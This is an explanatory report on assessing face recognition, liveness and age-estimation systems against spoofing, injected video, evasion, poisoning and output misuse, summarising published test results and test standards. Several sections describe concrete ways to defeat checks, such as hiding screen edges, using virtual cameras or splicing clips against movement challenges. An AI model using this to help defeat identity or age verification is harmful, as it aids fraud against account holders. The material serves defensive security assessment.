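# Security assessment of deployed face analysis systems: which attacks and misuses to test, and how to score missing evidence

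## What is a face analysis system, and where can it be attacked or misused?

A face analysis system is a camera, software and a surrounding procedure that together detect a human face and then verify an identity, search for one, or estimate something about the person, such as age or drowsiness. Phones unlock this way, border gates compare travellers with their passports, and police forces search video for wanted people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the phrase more narrowly, testing identity verification in one programme and the "analysis" of face images in another. The wider sense is more practical for a security assessment because liveness checks, which decide whether a real, present person is in front of the camera, mainly protect recognition systems, even though NIST tests them under analysis.

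### One image, from camera to archive

Suppose a bank customer wants to raise her transfer limit, and the bank's app asks her to look into her phone's camera. The camera records a still or a few seconds of video. A detector searches the image for a face and marks landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The software then rotates, scales and crops the image to put those landmarks in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) cites a result in which this alignment alone raised the accuracy of one model, FaceNet, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of its errors.

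The next step is a quality check. *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems* (Busch) describes an international standard, ISO/IEC 29794-5, that scores a face image from 0 to 100 by how useful it will be for recognition. Separate measures, such as head angle, let the app tell the customer what to correct. The liveness check, which the standards call presentation attack detection, comes after that. Simple versions inspect only the recorded pictures. Others ask the user to blink or turn her head, or use extra hardware such as near-infrared lighting (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*).

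If the face passes, a model reduces it to a template, a list of numbers that the system can compare with other templates. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) defines this process using a function F that turns a face image into a template. When the customer first registered (enrolment), the system took an image b and stored t = F(b). Now it takes a new image b′, computes F(b′) and returns either "accept" or "reject". In practice, it measures the similarity s of the two templates and accepts if s(F(b′), t) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. An impersonator, who doesn't know t, must find an image b′ that the system accepts. The definition doesn't require b′ to show a living person, which is why the liveness check is a separate step.

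The software then passes on its decision, and the bank raises the limit or a clerk reviews the refusal. The system keeps the template, usually a log entry, and sometimes the image.

### What an attacker wants from each task

The bank's system performs verification, which means it compares a face with one claimed identity. An attacker wants the system to mistake him for the customer so that he can empty her account.

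In identification, the system compares a face with every template in a gallery, the set of enrolled people. Operators call the gallery a watchlist when it holds people they are looking for. A gambler banned from a casino wants the camera at the door to find no match, whereas the bank fraudster wants a match. A system may resist one of these attacks much better than the other.

Estimation software produces a number or a category from a face and acts on that, without identifying the person. Some people want the result to be wrong. A sixteen-year-old at a self-service till wants an age estimate above the legal limit. A drowsy lorry driver with a delivery to make wants the drowsiness monitor to classify him as alert. A bored job applicant may want an emotion-scoring interview tool to score her as enthusiastic.

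### Where the attacks enter

An attacker can show the camera an artefact such as a photograph, a screen or a mask. This is called a presentation attack, or spoofing. The attacker needs a likeness of the victim, which is often available on social media. *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems* (Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva, 2023) reviewed 233 papers and concluded that some of the most severe threats do not require great technical sophistication. Its simplest example is a printed photograph.

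In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the lens and feeds images or video directly into the system, for instance through a virtual camera, a program that the phone or laptop treats as a real camera. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems*, rate injected deepfakes as highly likely, the same rating they give presentation attacks, and injected genuine footage of the victim as moderately likely. These ratings are based on the judgement of engineers at Amazon's cloud business, not on a count of incidents.

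Evasion targets the steps that find and interpret the face. A person changes their appearance or image so that the detector misses them, the matcher fails to recognise them, or the estimator gives a wrong estimate. They can do this physically, with make-up or patterned glasses, or digitally, with an adversarial example, which is an input altered by optimisation until a model gives a wrong answer. The changes are often too small for a person to notice.

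Here, "evasion" means changing one's own appearance or image so that the system misses, fails to recognise or misreads the face. The word causes confusion because machine-learning researchers use it much more broadly, for almost any attempt to make a deployed model answer wrongly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists under evasion more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity service ID.me in the second half of 2020, in which people wore masks, used deepfakes or presented images of others. Biometrics specialists use the word only for avoiding recognition as oneself, and call trying to be recognised as someone else "impersonation". The definition here is slightly wider than theirs because it includes, for example, a teenager who makes himself look older. An artefact held up or worn as a false face counts as a presentation attack, whatever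 its user hopes to gain.

Data poisoning happens before the customer picks up her phone. The attacker corrupts the images the model learns from, or the faces the system enrols, so that the system later fails in a way that suits him. One form, the backdoor, makes the model misbehave only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. Attacking enrolment is easier. Busch describes how an applicant can submit a passport photograph that blends his face with an accomplice's, after which both may match the same document.

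Misuse of outputs happens at the end of the chain, in the decision, the human action and the archive. It can happen without anyone deceiving the software. For example, a police employee with authorized access might run a photograph of a former partner through the search tool, which is misuse even though the system works as intended.

Attackers can also use ordinary computer intrusion against every link. The standard diagram that Busch reproduces shows them overriding the comparison software, changing a score and tampering with the database. Any bank would test for such break-ins even without a face analysis system, so the five families above cover only what is specific to these systems.

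### Four error rates and a movable threshold

A single percentage cannot describe the accuracy of a face recognition algorithm, as the NIST scientist Patrick Grother explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Matching alone has two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. The liveness check has two more. The missed-attack rate (APCER in the standards) is the share of presentation attacks of a given type that it accepts as genuine, and the false-alarm rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks.

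The invented figures below show the bank's system at two settings. The strict setting has higher thresholds for both matching and liveness.

| Error rate | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| False match | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 10 of 10,000 (0.1%) |
| False non-match | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Missed attack, printed photographs | 4 of 200 (2%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Missed attack, silicone masks | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
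| False alarm | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |

Tighter security is less convenient for genuine customers, who have to pass both checks. If the errors are independent, a genuine customer gets through on the first try with probability 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, at the lenient setting and 0.95 × 0.94, or about 89%, at the strict one. Moving to the strict setting therefore raises first-try rejections from about 3% to about 11%. The table also shows why testers count missed attacks separately for each type. Pooling the lenient figures gives 64 misses in 400, or 16%, which is not the miss rate for either photographs or masks.

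A missed-attack rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, because a check that rejects everyone misses no attacks. Ngan and colleagues therefore hold one rate at 1% and report the other. Limiting false alarms suits a border gate, where fraud is rare and queues are long. One successful fraud is expensive for a bank, so it would rather limit missed attacks and accept complaints about false alarms.

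In identification, the chance of a false match grows with the size of the gallery. If f is the false match rate of a single comparison and the gallery holds N people, a passer-by who is not in the gallery has a 1 − (1 − f)^N chance of matching at least one of them, again assuming independence. With f at 0.1%, the strict setting above, and a watchlist of 10,000, each such passer-by would match ten people on average. To reduce the chance of any false match to 1% per passer-by, the operator needs an f of about one in a million, and the higher threshold this requires will make the system miss more of the wanted people. Estimation involves a similar trade-off. A shop that sets its age check at 25 instead of 18 sells less alcohol to children but asks more adults for ID.

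### Who the attacker is

A missed-attack rate depends on the attacker, so testers start with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and number of attempts. The goal follows from the task, as with the fraudster and the gambler. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the model and its training data, from black-box attackers, who can use only the interface open to any user. They call the black-box case the most practical and use the white-box case to measure the worst possible outcome. An impersonator usually knows neither the function F nor the victim's enrolled image, according to *Casting the Net!*, but a thief who holds the victim's passport has the reference photograph.

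The attack families differ more in the access they require than in the skill. A presentation attack requires a likeness and brief access to the camera, injection requires control of the device or the network, and poisoning requires the ability to alter the training or enrolment data. A backdoor attacker must both corrupt the training data and later show the trigger to the finished system. A staff password is enough to misuse the system's outputs.

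Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. At the lenient setting, a printed photograph gets past the liveness check 2% of the time. If tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, in three tries and 64% in fifty. Real tries are seldom independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal does better. He learns fastest when the system reveals its similarity score along with the verdict. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) needed only 100 such scores per identity to impersonate people to a commercial service at a strict threshold. Limiting attempts and withholding scores are therefore part of the defence, and an assessor who examines only the model will miss them.

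A threat model also limits what a test result can mean. *Ghost Attack* (2026) presents an optical apparatus that an intruder with little time and minimal skill could carry hidden in a briefcase and use at an indoor security kiosk. If a kiosk resists this attack, that is not evidence that it would resist a dishonest supplier with access to the training data.

### Accuracy, resilience and the whole system

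An assessor has to distinguish three properties. Accuracy is how rarely the system makes mistakes when people present their own faces and nobody is trying to cause an error. Adversarial resilience is how rarely it makes mistakes when someone chooses the input to cause one. Misuse resistance is how well the system and its procedures prevent unauthorised or unjustified use of its results, whether or not those results are correct.

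High accuracy is weak evidence of resilience because testers compute the false match rate from strangers who present their own faces, whereas a fraudster presents the customer's. A more accurate recogniser will match the customer's photograph to her template more reliably. For blended passport photographs, Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues (2024), in *TetraLoss*, call this the "morphing attack paradox", in which a recogniser becomes more vulnerable as it makes fewer errors on genuine pairs. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, see the same tendency in earlier studies of printed photographs and screens. These findings concern the matching step, and a good liveness check before it can stop the attack. Improving resilience can also reduce accuracy, since training a model to withstand adversarial examples usually makes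 it less accurate on ordinary images, as Vassilev and colleagues note. Accuracy can also make misuse worse, because a more accurate search tool makes it easier for a police employee with a grudge to find the right person.

The T-shirt experiments also show why an assessment should cover the deployed system as a whole. The attacker wears a shirt with the victim's face printed on it and covers his own face with his hands. The detector finds the printed face and passes on a crop of it. Most liveness checks examine only that crop, so they cannot detect that the face is at chest height. The weakness comes from how the detector and the liveness check are combined, and Ibsen and colleagues found a remedy in comparing the position of the face with that of the body.

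Testing a model in isolation can also exaggerate the danger. Croft and Du (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, found that the choice of face detector alone could cut the success of adversarial images by up to 78%. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, ran photographs altered to defeat recognition through a realistic sequence of detection, alignment and cropping. One standard attack method lost 56% of its effect and another lost only 7%, so an assessor cannot assume a fixed reduction. They also found that thresholds researchers had copied from paper to paper since 2021 produced 2.3% to 5.4% false matches on uncropped images instead of the nominal 1%, so a threshold should be used only with the pipeline on which it was calibrated.

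Even a large, careful laboratory test leaves out parts of the chain. NIST ran its liveness evaluation on stored images, with no live camera or users, and Ngan and colleagues say that such tests do not capture every aspect of an operational system. Xu and colleagues argue that the weakest module determines the security of the whole system. Because an attacker can look for that module, the assessor has to examine the assembled chain, including the clerk who handles refusals, in the version and at the settings the operator uses.

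## Can it be fooled by a photograph, a screen or a mask?

Many systems can be fooled this way. In the most recent US government test with published results, one of eighteen liveness checks stopped every artefact the testers showed it. Eleven of the twelve that worked from stored images accepted more attacks than the organisers allowed. Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the artefact as on the product, because each kind of liveness check looks for a particular physical difference between a living face and a copy, and some copies don't have that difference.

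### What a liveness check looks for

Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, lists three categories of check from the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1. A passive check only examines the images the camera records. The second kind provokes an involuntary response, for example by flashing random colours at the face, and the third asks for a voluntary response, such as a smile at a given moment. Vendors tend to call both the second and third kinds "active", though the standard does not define the word.

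Passive checks rely heavily on texture. A printer builds skin tones from dots of ink, paper has a more even sheen than skin, and photographing a photograph loses fine detail such as pores. Developers train a neural network to tell genuine images from fake ones by such traces. Screens leave moiré, the wavy bands that appear when one fine grid overlies another, in this case the screen's pixels and the camera's. If the image of the screen's pixels falls on the sensor at intervals of 1.05 camera pixels, the grids move in and out of alignment every 1 / (1 − 1/1.05) = 21 camera pixels, and faint bands appear at that spacing. An attacker can weaken the bands by moving the screen or letting it go slightly out of focus. A silicone mask has no ink dots or pixel grid, so a texture check has to recognise the material itself.

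Depth cues expose flat photographs and screens. Suppose a customer's nose is 30 cm from her phone and her ears are 40 cm away. When she moves the phone 5 cm sideways, her nose shifts a third further across the picture than her ears (in proportion to 5/30 rather than 5/40). Every point of a flat photograph held square to the phone shifts by the same amount. A bent paper mask imitates part of this difference, and a moulded mask imitates nearly all of it. A single still image contains no movement, so the network has to infer depth from shading, which a good photograph reproduces. Some methods also use several seconds of video to look for the slight change in skin colour at each heartbeat. A thick mask hides this change, but poor light and heavy video compression hide it too, so the method may reject a real person.

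Asking the user to move defeats a printed photograph, which cannot blink. It also defeats a video recorded in advance, provided the request is unpredictable. If an app asks for two movements, each chosen at random from four, a recording of one fixed pair matches one time in sixteen, and an attacker with three tries succeeds about 18% of the time. Coloured light is harder to anticipate. The app flashes colours on the phone's screen and checks that the face reflects them in the same order. Five flashes chosen from four colours have 1,024 possible sequences, so an attacker with three recordings has about a 0.3% chance of success. A tablet held up to the camera also emits its own light and reflects little of the app's. However, bright sunlight can make the reflection from a genuine face too faint to detect.

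Neither method does much against an attacker who can respond in person. Someone in a flexible mask can turn his head on request, and the mask's face-shaped surface reflects the coloured light. Someone in a paper mask with eye holes can blink. Face-swapping software can put the victim's face on the attacker's moving head and show the result on a screen in real time. The swapped face follows every requested movement, although coloured light may still reveal the screen.

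Special hardware can record information that an ordinary camera does not. Ngan and colleagues mention near-infrared lamps and time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance from the delay of reflected light. Phone and tablet screens emit almost no near-infrared light, so a face on a screen nearly disappears in an infrared picture. A depth sensor can show that a print is flat. According to Apple's 2017 security guide, quoted by Schuckers, the iPhone X takes its flat images and depth maps in random order and projects a pattern unique to the device as a further precaution.

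Masks remain hard to detect because they have real depth. Schuckers also shows an example in which researchers projected a face onto a mannequin head and onto white 3D-printed masks, combining real depth with photographic skin. An operator who lets customers enrol with any laptop webcam has no special hardware for detecting such attacks and must rely on software.

### How a laboratory runs the test

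ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test a system against these attacks and report the results. The laboratory first makes artefacts and groups them by production method into what the standard calls species, such as matt prints from one model of printer or silicone masks from one recipe. Testers present each species many times, and real people use the system at the same settings. The laboratory calculates a missed-attack rate for each species and separately counts presentations that produce no response. For species of similar difficulty, it reports the highest rate rather than the average.

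In the NIST study, pooling results across attack types hides a weakness in one algorithm. The algorithm, from the developer Cyberlink, missed 18% of one attack type, 13% of another, and about 1% of two more. Its pooled miss rate is only 5% because 70% of the images belong to one of the two types it rarely missed. An attacker who knew the results would use the type that succeeds 18% of the time.

The standard also defines a rate for the whole system (IAPAR), which counts an impersonation as successful only if the artefact passes the liveness check and matches the victim. A crude mask, for example, may pass the liveness check without matching the victim. This rate is more relevant to a bank than the missed-attack rate, and cannot exceed it for the same set of presentations.

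The standard defines neither levels of attack nor acceptable error rates, so the test laboratory iBeta sets its own, according to *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* by Paravision, a vendor of face recognition software. Paravision reports that iBeta requires 0% missed attacks, often tolerates 15% false alarms, and publishes only the names of those who pass. A product that wrongly rejects about one genuine customer in seven can therefore appear on the same list as one that rejects none.

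### What levels A, B and C mean

Several test programmes sort artefacts by the effort needed to make them. The scheme below comes from Schuckers's account of the 2025 requirements of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passwordless login.

| Level | Time, skill and equipment | Typical face artefacts | Likeness the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under a day; layman; standard equipment | Paper print, photograph on a phone | Photograph from social media |
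| B | Under a week; proficient; some specialised equipment | Paper mask, video with movement and blinking | Video or high-quality photograph |
| C | Over a week; expert; specialised or custom-made equipment | Silicone or theatrical mask, deepfake on a display | 3D information about the face |

Placing deepfakes at level C already looks out of date. Schuckers quotes a December 2024 *Forbes* warning that attackers can swap faces in real time using a single photograph, and her slides include a demonstration of a real-time deepfake imitating the keynote speaker at a 2025 conference. If the software is free and the photograph is on social media, the attacker needs little more than for a level A attack. A reviewer should therefore record the hours, money and skill that an artefact took, rather than just copy a letter from the table.

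The letters also describe how much effort an attack takes, not how hard it is for the system to detect. A check trained mainly on expensive masks may do worse on a cheap printed photo.

### The 2023 baseline

Ngan and colleagues ran 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images, covering nine types of attack, and 21,000 genuine ones. All the algorithms were passive software. Developers submitted them in January and February 2023, so the results describe technology that is nearly four years old. The test conditions were also easy, with a fixed colour camera and one cooperative person near the centre of the picture.

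NIST tested every algorithm on detecting impersonation and 27 of them also on detecting people hiding their identity. The second task matters more for a watchlist than for a bank. The table gives missed-attack rates on still images, with each algorithm's threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of genuine images. NIST described only the attack types that several developers could detect and identified the others by number.

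| Attack type (images in the impersonation task) | Impersonation: best algorithm | Impersonation: tenth best | Concealment: best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges visible (1,417) | 0% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Photograph or screen, edges out of view (1,417) | 0.5% | 6% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask (207) | 0% | 6% | 5% |
| Type 7 (4,573) | 1.2% | 42% | 14% |
| Type 1 (1,119) | 7% | 47% | 13% |
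| Type 4 (619) | 13% | 59% | 62% |

Four algorithms from three companies detected every photograph and screen with visible edges. Silicone masks, which the FIDO scheme puts at the top level, were nearly as easy for the best software to detect. But even the best algorithm missed 13% of type 4 attacks in the impersonation task and 62% in the concealment task. Adjusting the threshold to miss only 1% of type 4 impersonations would have meant rejecting at least 20% of genuine images with any of the algorithms.

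Algorithms that detected one type of attack well did not necessarily detect others well. An algorithm from the US company ID R&D missed no photographs or screens with visible edges, but it missed 42% of type 4 attacks and 42% of type 7 attacks. A vendor who quoted only the first result would mislead a buyer, even though the figure is accurate.

The error rates of all the algorithms rose when the image was zoomed in until the edge of the paper or tablet, and the hands holding it, were out of view (second row of the table). An algorithm from the French company Idemia went from missing no impersonations to missing 2.8%. One from the Spanish developer Alice Biometrics also went from missing none to ranking outside the top ten, which means it missed roughly 6% or more. In the concealment task, the error rate of an algorithm from the US company Aware rose from 8% to 31%.

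The most likely explanation is that the algorithms had learned to detect the frame and fingers as well as the copied face. Those are reasonable clues when visible, but an attacker can remove them by holding the tablet closer, and an app removes them if it sends only a tight crop of the face to its liveness check. The figures for attacks without visible edges are therefore a safer guide for selfie checks.

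Two simple changes improved detection. Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, and the combination outperformed the best single algorithm on every impersonation type. Using video also helped some algorithms. One from the Saudi developer STCON missed 9% of attacks in still images and 3% in video of the same sessions, while Cyberlink's best algorithm missed none in either. The comparison included only 79 attack videos, so one extra miss changes a rate by more than a percentage point, and small gains are weak evidence of improvement.

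### The current picture

Newer evidence comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the Maryland Test Facility ran for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It tested products that let people prove their identity remotely, as the bank customer does with her phone. Vendors announced their liveness results in March 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives the main figures for six active and twelve passive systems.

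The organisers measured missed attacks, false alarms and speed, and for active systems also user satisfaction. For each measure they set a minimum standard, which they call a threshold, and a stricter goal. The threshold for false alarms was 5%. For missed attacks, an active system with a rate of 3.3% met the threshold, while a passive system with a rate of 1.7% met the threshold but not the goal.

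In the Rally, live participants used each "active" system from start to finish, while "passive" systems processed samples collected earlier, as the vendor Identy explains in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). Identy's own entry ran in the active track although it asks users for no gestures. The Rally therefore compared products that control the capture with products that process images supplied to them, rather than comparing blinking on request with sitting still.

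| Measure | Active systems meeting at least the minimum | Passive systems meeting at least the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | 3 of 6 | 1 of 12 |
| False alarms | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |

Most passive products rarely rejected genuine users but let too many attacks through. Some might have met the security minimum at a stricter threshold, with more false alarms, but we cannot tell from results at only one operating point per product.

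The exception was Paravision's passive entry, with 1.7% missed attacks and under 0.5% false alarms. Paravision (2026) reports that the next-best passive system's error rate was eight times its own, which would be roughly 14% if the comparison refers to missed attacks. The identity-verification company Incode says it had the second-lowest missed-attack rate among the passive systems, but the second-place system still fell short of the minimum.

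Paravision concludes that passive liveness is no longer the weaker option, and says that its entry beat the best active system on security. The results show only that one passive product did very well and beat Idemia's, the active system that met every minimum. Idemia's system missed 3.3% of attacks, raised false alarms on 4.8% of genuine presentations and took an average of 23 seconds per transaction. Identy's active system missed no attacks, but it failed on convenience because it raised false alarms on 6% of genuine presentations, one point over the limit. A bank worried about large transfers might well prefer Identy's system.

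A reviewer cannot assume that a product that stops elaborate attacks also stops prints and screens. Aware entered both the active and passive tracks, and its active system stopped every class A and B attack, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. Its passive system stopped every class C attack. But only Paravision's passive entry met the minimum requirement for missed attacks, so Aware's passive system must have missed too many attacks in the easier classes.

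An earlier DHS round shows how much results depend on the particular test. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of prints and screens, and the worst missed 88%. Error rates also varied by smartphone model. Idemia's liveness detection caught every attempt in that round, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, whereas its active entry in the Rally missed 3.3%. The artefacts, phones and software version may all have changed, so the difference does not necessarily mean the product got worse.

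DHS has since described a second Rally with tougher datasets and deepfake detection (Singal, 2026, *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*). It published the first Rally's results under aliases but plans to publish the third's under the vendors' names.

### Better masks and longer distances

LivDet-Face, a competition organised by Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, focuses on harder artefacts. The 2026 edition had eleven entrants and ten attack types, including a new 3D mask with make-up in skin tones. Incode, which won the video category, reports an average error of 4.74% for itself and 8.94% for the runner-up. Incode also reports that high-quality 3D masks and skin-tone masks with hair were the toughest types.

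These figures are the winner's averages of missed attacks and false alarms. An average of 4.74% could mean that a system misses nearly 9.5% of attacks and never rejects a real person, or the reverse. The organisers of the 2024 edition, Igene, Hossain and colleagues (2024), report in *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)* that the best video entry had an average error of 4.13%. The attacks have changed since then, so the slightly higher error in 2026 does not show a decline. It is consistent with the view of Schuckers, who still described liveness detection as "not a solved problem" in slides from June 2026.

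All these tests concern a face close to the camera. The operator of a camera above a station entrance cannot ask passers-by to blink, and the camera captures fewer pixels of each face. Through the same lens, a face 400 pixels wide at one metre is only 4 pixels wide at 100 metres, so long-range cameras need strong magnification, and fine texture is often lost first. Researchers have only recently built test data for this case. Schuckers describes a collection of real and disguised faces from 283 sessions, indoors and outdoors, at fixed distances of 1 to 100 metres, and *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) provides a video benchmark over the same range. Operators of fixed cameras should not rely on a missed-attack rate from a selfie test.

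### When any face will do

To impersonate a bank customer, a fraudster needs an artefact that looks alive and resembles that customer. An age check doesn't compare the face with anyone else's, so the artefact only has to look alive and old enough, and the face can be synthetic.

In July 2025, as new age-check duties took effect in the UK, users of the chat service Discord reported passing its facial age check by pointing the camera at a screen showing Sam Porter Bridges, the bearded main character of the video game *Death Stranding*. The check required mouth movements, which players could produce by changing the character's expression in the game's photo mode. The magazine *PC Gamer* tried this and also passed.

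The artefact was a face on a screen, which leading algorithms had detected almost perfectly in NIST's test two years earlier. A given service may not use such a detector, or may not have set it strictly. An age check for a chat service must also admit millions of impatient adults, so its operator has a reason to keep false alarms low. The reports don't provide a missed-attack rate, since people who tried the trick and failed had little reason to post about it. They do show that a teenager could attempt the attack with equipment he already had at home.

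The same reasoning applies to other estimators. If a drowsiness monitor accepts a photograph of an alert driver, it has been fooled, regardless of who is in the photograph.

### What to test and what to write down

A reviewer should test the deployed product on the devices its users have, starting with the cheap artefacts. For a phone app, these are prints and screens, shown first with their edges in view and then so close that the edges disappear. Next come a paper mask with eye holes, a video containing the requested movements, and a live face swap on a second screen. If the system protects something valuable enough to justify a week of an expert's work, the reviewer should also try a rigid mask and a flexible one. Tests of kiosks and gates should add the printed T-shirt, and tests of age checks should add older strangers and computer-generated faces. The reviewer should also test genuine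 users of different ages at the same settings, which is an easy way to check a report by Paravision, a competitor, that some active systems in the Rally made more errors with older people.

How much a test with no misses can show depends on the number of presentations. A system that misses 1% of attacks of some type will still stop 300 independent presentations in a row about 5% of the time, so a claim of "under 1%" needs roughly 300 presentations without a miss. The best algorithm missed none of NIST's 207 silicone-mask images, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%. Repeated presentations of one mask count for less than the same number of independent ones, because they mostly show how the system handles that mask. Testing several masks, made from several people's faces, provides more evidence than extra repetitions.

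For each type of artefact, the record should contain:

- the recipe, with the hours, cost and skill it took and the source of the likeness;
- the software version, threshold, device, lighting and distance;
- the numbers of presentations accepted, rejected and left without a response;
- for verification, how many of the accepted artefacts also matched the victim;
- the false-alarm rate for genuine users at the same settings.

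The reviewer should separately count presentations that get no response from the system. Ngan and colleagues treated an algorithm's failure to process an image as a detected attack, which makes sense for a gate that stays shut after an error. But if an app sends customers to a video call with a clerk after three failures, the same errors let the attacker reach the clerk, so the reviewer should also test the mask on that call.

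## Can false video be fed in behind the camera?

An attacker can feed in false video if he controls the device that holds the camera or the connection that carries its pictures. When a bank checks identity remotely, for example, customers and fraudsters alike use their own phones, which the bank does not control. A liveness check that examines only the picture can stop every mask and still accept false video, because it does not verify that the picture came from a real camera.

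Suppose a fraudster steals a recording that a customer made for an earlier identity check and sends it to the bank in place of live video. The recording shows real skin with real depth, with no paper edge or screen to detect. If such recordings look identical to genuine customers' live video, a check based only on the image must accept both equally often. Its missed-attack rate is then 1 minus its false-alarm rate, so a check that rejects 1% of genuine customers accepts 99% of the stolen recordings. Better training cannot change this, so the bank needs either evidence of where the video came from or a request that an old recording cannot satisfy.

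Injection also helps an attacker who has only a deepfake. Carta (2025) reports in *Injection attack* that good liveness checks now easily detect a screen held up to the camera. An injected fake video stream needs no screen and loses little or no image quality. Carta directs the test laboratory CLR Labs and edits both the European standard and the planned international standard on these attacks.

### False content and the route it takes

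An injection attack combines false content with a route into the system. The first working draft of ISO/IEC's international standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), calls the content an "injection attack instrument" and the route an "injection attack method".

The injected video may be an unaltered recording of the victim, several recordings joined together, a face swap, or a photograph animated by software. Attackers can prepare these in advance or produce them live. Someone who wants to open an account under an invented identity can use a wholly generated face, which belongs to no real person.

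An attacker can feed in false video in two ways. One is to make the app take pictures from a fake camera, using a virtual camera or an emulator (a program that imitates a phone on a computer). The other is to replace a real camera's pictures before they reach the recognition software. Both require some control over the device or the connection. This is easier on a computer than on a phone, where the attacker often has to modify the operating system.

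To succeed, an attacker needs both a way to feed video in behind the camera and a fake that the system accepts. A defender can therefore stop the attack by blocking the feed or rejecting the fake, and ISO/IEC recommends doing both.

### The defences and their limits

Device and app attestation protects the video's route to the bank. Hardware in the phone signs a statement that the operating system and the bank's app are unmodified, and the bank's server checks the signature before it accepts any video. The statement is only as reliable as the phone. *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？* (马, 于 and 王, 2026), a China National Radio report, quotes the Fudan University researcher Zhang Xiaohan as saying that some low-end phones, and phones whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions, cannot protect data from tampering. A bank that refuses all such phones will turn away some honest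 customers. Laptop browsers usually offer no comparable proof.

With signed capture, the device cryptographically signs the video together with a one-time number from the server, which exposes altered frames and old recordings. Video is unprotected until it is signed, so if the app does the signing, a fake camera can supply false pictures and the signature will still be valid. Signing inside the camera would close this gap. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider that technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, and many consumer cameras remain unprotected.

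An app can also look for signs of a virtual camera or an emulator. One sign is that the phone's motion sensor registers no movement while the picture sways. But these checks run on the attacker's own device, where he can study them and falsify their results. Developers disguise the code, but this may only delay a determined expert.

Unpredictable challenges work against prepared recordings here too, provided there are enough of them. ISO/IEC suggests more than a hundred possible sequences, which the server should choose and check so that the attacker cannot alter them on the phone. Five movements in random order give 120 sequences (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so a single prepared video matches one request in 120. But an attacker who can play clips on demand needs only five, one for each movement. The 120 sequences then add little protection unless the system detects the joins between clips.

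A live face swap can still make any movement the system requests, and a coloured-light check has less to detect because there is no tablet in front of the camera. Zhang says AI video has become good at reproducing both the requested movements and the coloured reflections.

Detectors of generated images look for faults such as blur around the mouth or eyes. They work best against live face swaps, which tend to have more faults than videos prepared in advance. Asking the user to pass a hand in front of the face can produce more faults. A genuine recording has none of these faults, so a system also needs unpredictable challenges. Detectors also become less effective as generators improve. Wei Jiaqi, a security specialist interviewed in *热点回应丨“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级* (崔, 2026), therefore wants testers to use the newest generators and unfamiliar combinations of attacks as well as known samples.

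The last defence is for the server to monitor repeated attempts. This matters more for injection than for masks because an attacker who has found a way to inject video can automate it. A limit on tries per account is not enough. If false video passes 5% of the time and each account allows three independent tries, an attacker who works through 1,000 accounts will get into about 143 of them (1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%). The server also has to look for the same device, network address or background across accounts. Attackers can vary all of these, and monitoring may not protect the first victims. Zhang adds that running elaborate checks on every request may cost too much.

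### What CEN/TS 18099 tests

The European standards committee, CEN, published the first formal test method for these attacks in November 2024. CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is a technical specification that is initially valid for three years, after which it may become a full European standard. The ISO/IEC draft builds on it and describes the procedure in detail.

The laboratory starts from a "security target", a document that describes the product, the threats and the defences. Its testers try to open a route and then send false content through it, beginning with the simplest attacks. If they can reproduce a successful attack, they have found a vulnerability. The testers look for an opening rather than estimate a missed-attack rate, because a fraudster can use one reliable opening repeatedly.

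The draft has three levels. Persona (2026), an identity-verification vendor, gives the same minimum numbers of routes and content types for the European specification.

| Level | Kinds of false content | Routes | Effort | Difficulty scores of attacks that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Developer's own statement, or 2 to 3 person-days at a laboratory | Up to 19 |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days | Up to 39 |
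| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days | All, including 40 and above |

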